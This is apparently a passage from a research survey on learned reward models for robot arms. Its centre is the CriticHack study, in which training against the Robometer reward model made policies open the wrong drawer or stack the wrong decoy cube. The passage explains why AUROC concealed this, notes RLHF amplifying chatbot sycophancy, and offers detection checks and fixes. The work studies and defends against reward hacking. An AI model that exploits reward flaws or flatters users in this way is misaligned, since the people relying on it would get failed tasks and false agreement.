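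A natural response is to measure accuracy on the policy's own attempts. That removes one source of error, but it isn't enough either.

### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a failed attempt as opening the wrong drawer if the arm pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

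They then trained this policy with different rewards and kept everything else the same.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer openings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The figures for Robometer and the simulator are averages over five training runs, and the others are averages over three. In all five Robometer runs, the policy opened the wrong drawer more often after training, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The small increase with the simulator's measurement could easily be due to chance. Since only the reward differed, the learned rewards must have caused the extra wrong-drawer openings.

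The developers' recipe ends an attempt as soon as Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89% of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and only 73% of successful ones. The recipe would therefore often stop the arm just after it opened the wrong drawer and reward it for finishing.

The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, making 120 attempts per condition.

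| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer openings is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25 points). Each of the three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained with the simulator's measurement.

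A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working. Lee and colleagues' correlation can't show which failures became more common either, because it compares accuracy only with success.

### How good overall accuracy hid the problem

Robometer also looked accurate on the initial policy's own attempts. Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850, meaning that a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

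But most failures were easy to recognise, because the arm had achieved very little. Of the 424 failures, 352 were of this kind, and against them Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. Against the other 72, the wrong-drawer openings, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the failures:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the first term would have fallen to zero and the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. A developer could have concluded from that score that the reward model was decent.

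Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions to find out what affected Robometer's scores. With "pick up the cup", the average score of the successful attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores reflected that the instruction was to open a drawer, but not which drawer it specified.

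Robometer's training may explain this. Liang and colleagues taught it to use the instruction by pairing videos with instructions from other tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the instructed action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

A short calculation shows why successes and wrong-drawer openings rose together. Training usually keeps the new policy fairly close to the initial one. In an idealised form, it looks for the policy π that maximises

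E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward for an attempt and π₀ is the initial policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained policy's attempts differ from the initial policy's, and is zero only if they are identical. β sets the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so a large β means weak optimisation.

Now define a policy π\* that gives each attempt τ the probability

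π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this for π₀ and substituting it into the objective gives

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy, and training amounts to reweighting the initial policy's attempts by exp(r/β).

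When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome that made up a share p₀ of the attempts then ends up with a share of roughly

p₀ × [1 + (its mean reward − mean reward of all attempts) / β]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall average, even if it scores lower than success. On the drawer task the average was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved little.

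The table shows this calculation with Luo and colleagues' figures. It is only an illustration, because every attempt with the same outcome is given the same reward and 1/β is set to 1. The mean of 0.18 for other failures follows from the other numbers.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean reward | exp(reward) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 23% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 18% |
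| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 58% |

With training, successes and wrong-drawer openings both became more common, replacing failures that achieved little. This also happened in training runs that started from a different policy. Across 2,560 pairs of attempts from before and after training, 302 of those failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, and 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes.

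For their own prediction, Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the 512 initial attempts separately and chose β to match the rise in reward that training had achieved. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2 points. Across eight training runs, the average increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The method predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For a different reward, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, about twice the actual gain. Reweighting can only make existing behaviours more or less common, while training can also produce new ones.

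*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. If the reward model scores agreement higher than correction on average, light training makes agreement more common.

The condition also shows why opening the wrong drawer isn't one of Shang and colleagues' harmless cases. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in one attempt in seven, and Robometer scored those attempts far above the average.

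### When optimisation is strong

As β gets smaller, the highest scores dominate the weights, so it matters more which outcome scores highest. Luo and colleagues saw this in experiments that left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of random numbers for the policy to turn into movements. DSRL works similarly.

In two of these runs, the selector settled on the highest-scoring sequences. In one, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the other, wrong-drawer openings rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. Restricting a policy to behaviour it has already learned therefore doesn't protect it if the reward favours the wrong part of that behaviour. Anyone watching the success rate would have noticed a problem in these two runs, but not in the milder ones.

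### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues also used their explanation to make predictions, because fitting the drawer results after the fact would be weak evidence for it. In their second task, an arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lay nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one, and these were the two outcomes to compare.

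Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whether that was the correct cube or the nearly red decoy. When the decoy was in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted more wrong stacks. With the cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, so they predicted no increase in wrong stacks.

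| Correct cube | Other cube | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second position | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First position | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two cases without an increase, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Training with the same reward model therefore produced a good or bad policy depending on the positions of the cubes.

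The last row is also useful for designing training scenes. Including blue decoys in training taught the policy to pick the correct position even when the decoy was nearly red, because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube and the policy chose the position in the same way for both decoys.

### A cheap check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check. A developer runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the candidate reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more common.

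The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. It also worked on video of the physical arm, where wrong-drawer openings averaged 0.59 before training and all attempts averaged 0.10. Across further drawer experiments, the gap between the wrong-drawer mean and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer openings. The AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer openings had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change.

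The check still needs judgement, because the developer has to know which outcomes compete. Applying the drawer version to the stacking task would have given a false alarm. With the correct cube in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, yet wrong stacks disappeared. The check also finds only kinds of failure that somebody has thought to label, and it can't score a trick that the initial policy never produces.

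### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Wrong-drawer openings increased at every stage of training, so weaker optimisation doesn't solve the problem. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't solve it either, because the difference is higher for wrong-drawer openings than for successes.

Changing the images worked. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, re-rendered the video frames and gave them to Robometer. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing, and the average score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9, almost the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where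 wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the retrained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

Luo and colleagues tried a simpler fix, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, but successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the 88 original successes, so the rule would have withheld the reward from nearly all of them.

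Re-rendering requires a simulator that tracks where every object is, and in the drawer task such a simulator can measure success directly. The method should therefore be most useful for tasks where the objects are easy to list but success is hard to define, such as arranging a table neatly. It also corrects only one kind of mistake. For example, it wouldn't lower the score of a robot that wrenched open the correct drawer and broke its handle.

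Another option is to train a small classifier for the task. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 simulator-labelled drawer attempts, including attempts by policies from earlier training runs. Using it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings, while Robometer raised success by 8.4 points from the same starting policy. Multiplying the two scores did no better than the classifier alone. A few hundred labels from the task itself were more useful here than Robometer's million videos, but on a real robot somebody would have to supply them.

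This evidence comes from two simulated tasks, one of them repeated on a physical robot, and from policies built for a single task. The partly open upper drawer was also an unusually strong distraction. The reweighting formula is general, but it is unknown how often real tasks meet its condition.

### How much accuracy each use needs

Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that a reward must be more accurate when it is under more optimisation pressure, meaning a harder search for high scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts are failures that the judge scores above every real success. Choosing the highest-scoring of four attempts will select one of these failures about 4% of the time, and choosing from 100 attempts will do so 63% of the time. A training run of 5,040 attempts will almost certainly include such failures, and the training will then make them more common.

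Filtering recordings and choosing between finished attempts require the least accuracy, and the best current models are good enough for both. Monitoring a robot at work requires more, because the judge has to detect failures as they happen. Rewarding every step of training requires the most, because training pushes the policy toward situations in which motion or appearance looks like progress but the task hasn't advanced. No model in the survey's tests was good enough for monitoring or step-by-step reward.

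Even filtering, which puts little optimization pressure on the reward model, can fail if the model ranks attempts in the wrong order. In the survey's benchmark, the top tenth of attempts as ranked by Robometer contained about twice the share of fully completed attempts that a random selection would. But when Luo and colleagues ranked almost 21,000 attempts from one of their drawer studies, 156 of Robometer's top 256 opened the wrong drawer. A policy that imitated those 256 recordings would learn to open the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

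A hand-written formula is the most reliable kind of reward when a policy is optimized hard for the quantity it measures, as the simulator's drawer measurement showed. Training can still worsen anything the formula leaves out. The drawer measurement ignored the upper drawer, and training on it raised the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones, by about 5 percentage points. An engineer could add a one-line penalty for this. Reward code written by a language model has the same strengths, but the search for that code also optimizes against the fitness function, because it keeps the highest-scoring of several hundred programs.

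Plain imitation doesn't use a reward, but a policy trained on a reward learned from demonstrations optimizes that reward and can exploit its errors. This is why Singh and colleagues kept updating their classifier with the policy's latest attempts. The bound in *How to post-train on a surrogate* supports this approach, because new labels help most in situations that the policy is moving toward and the old data barely covers.

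General VLMs and trained reward models are the easiest for a policy to exploit, since they judge from appearance and usually stay fixed during training. The survey suggests using them first to choose between candidate attempts, then to reject known bad behaviour and make controlled updates to a policy, and last to train a policy fully against their scores.
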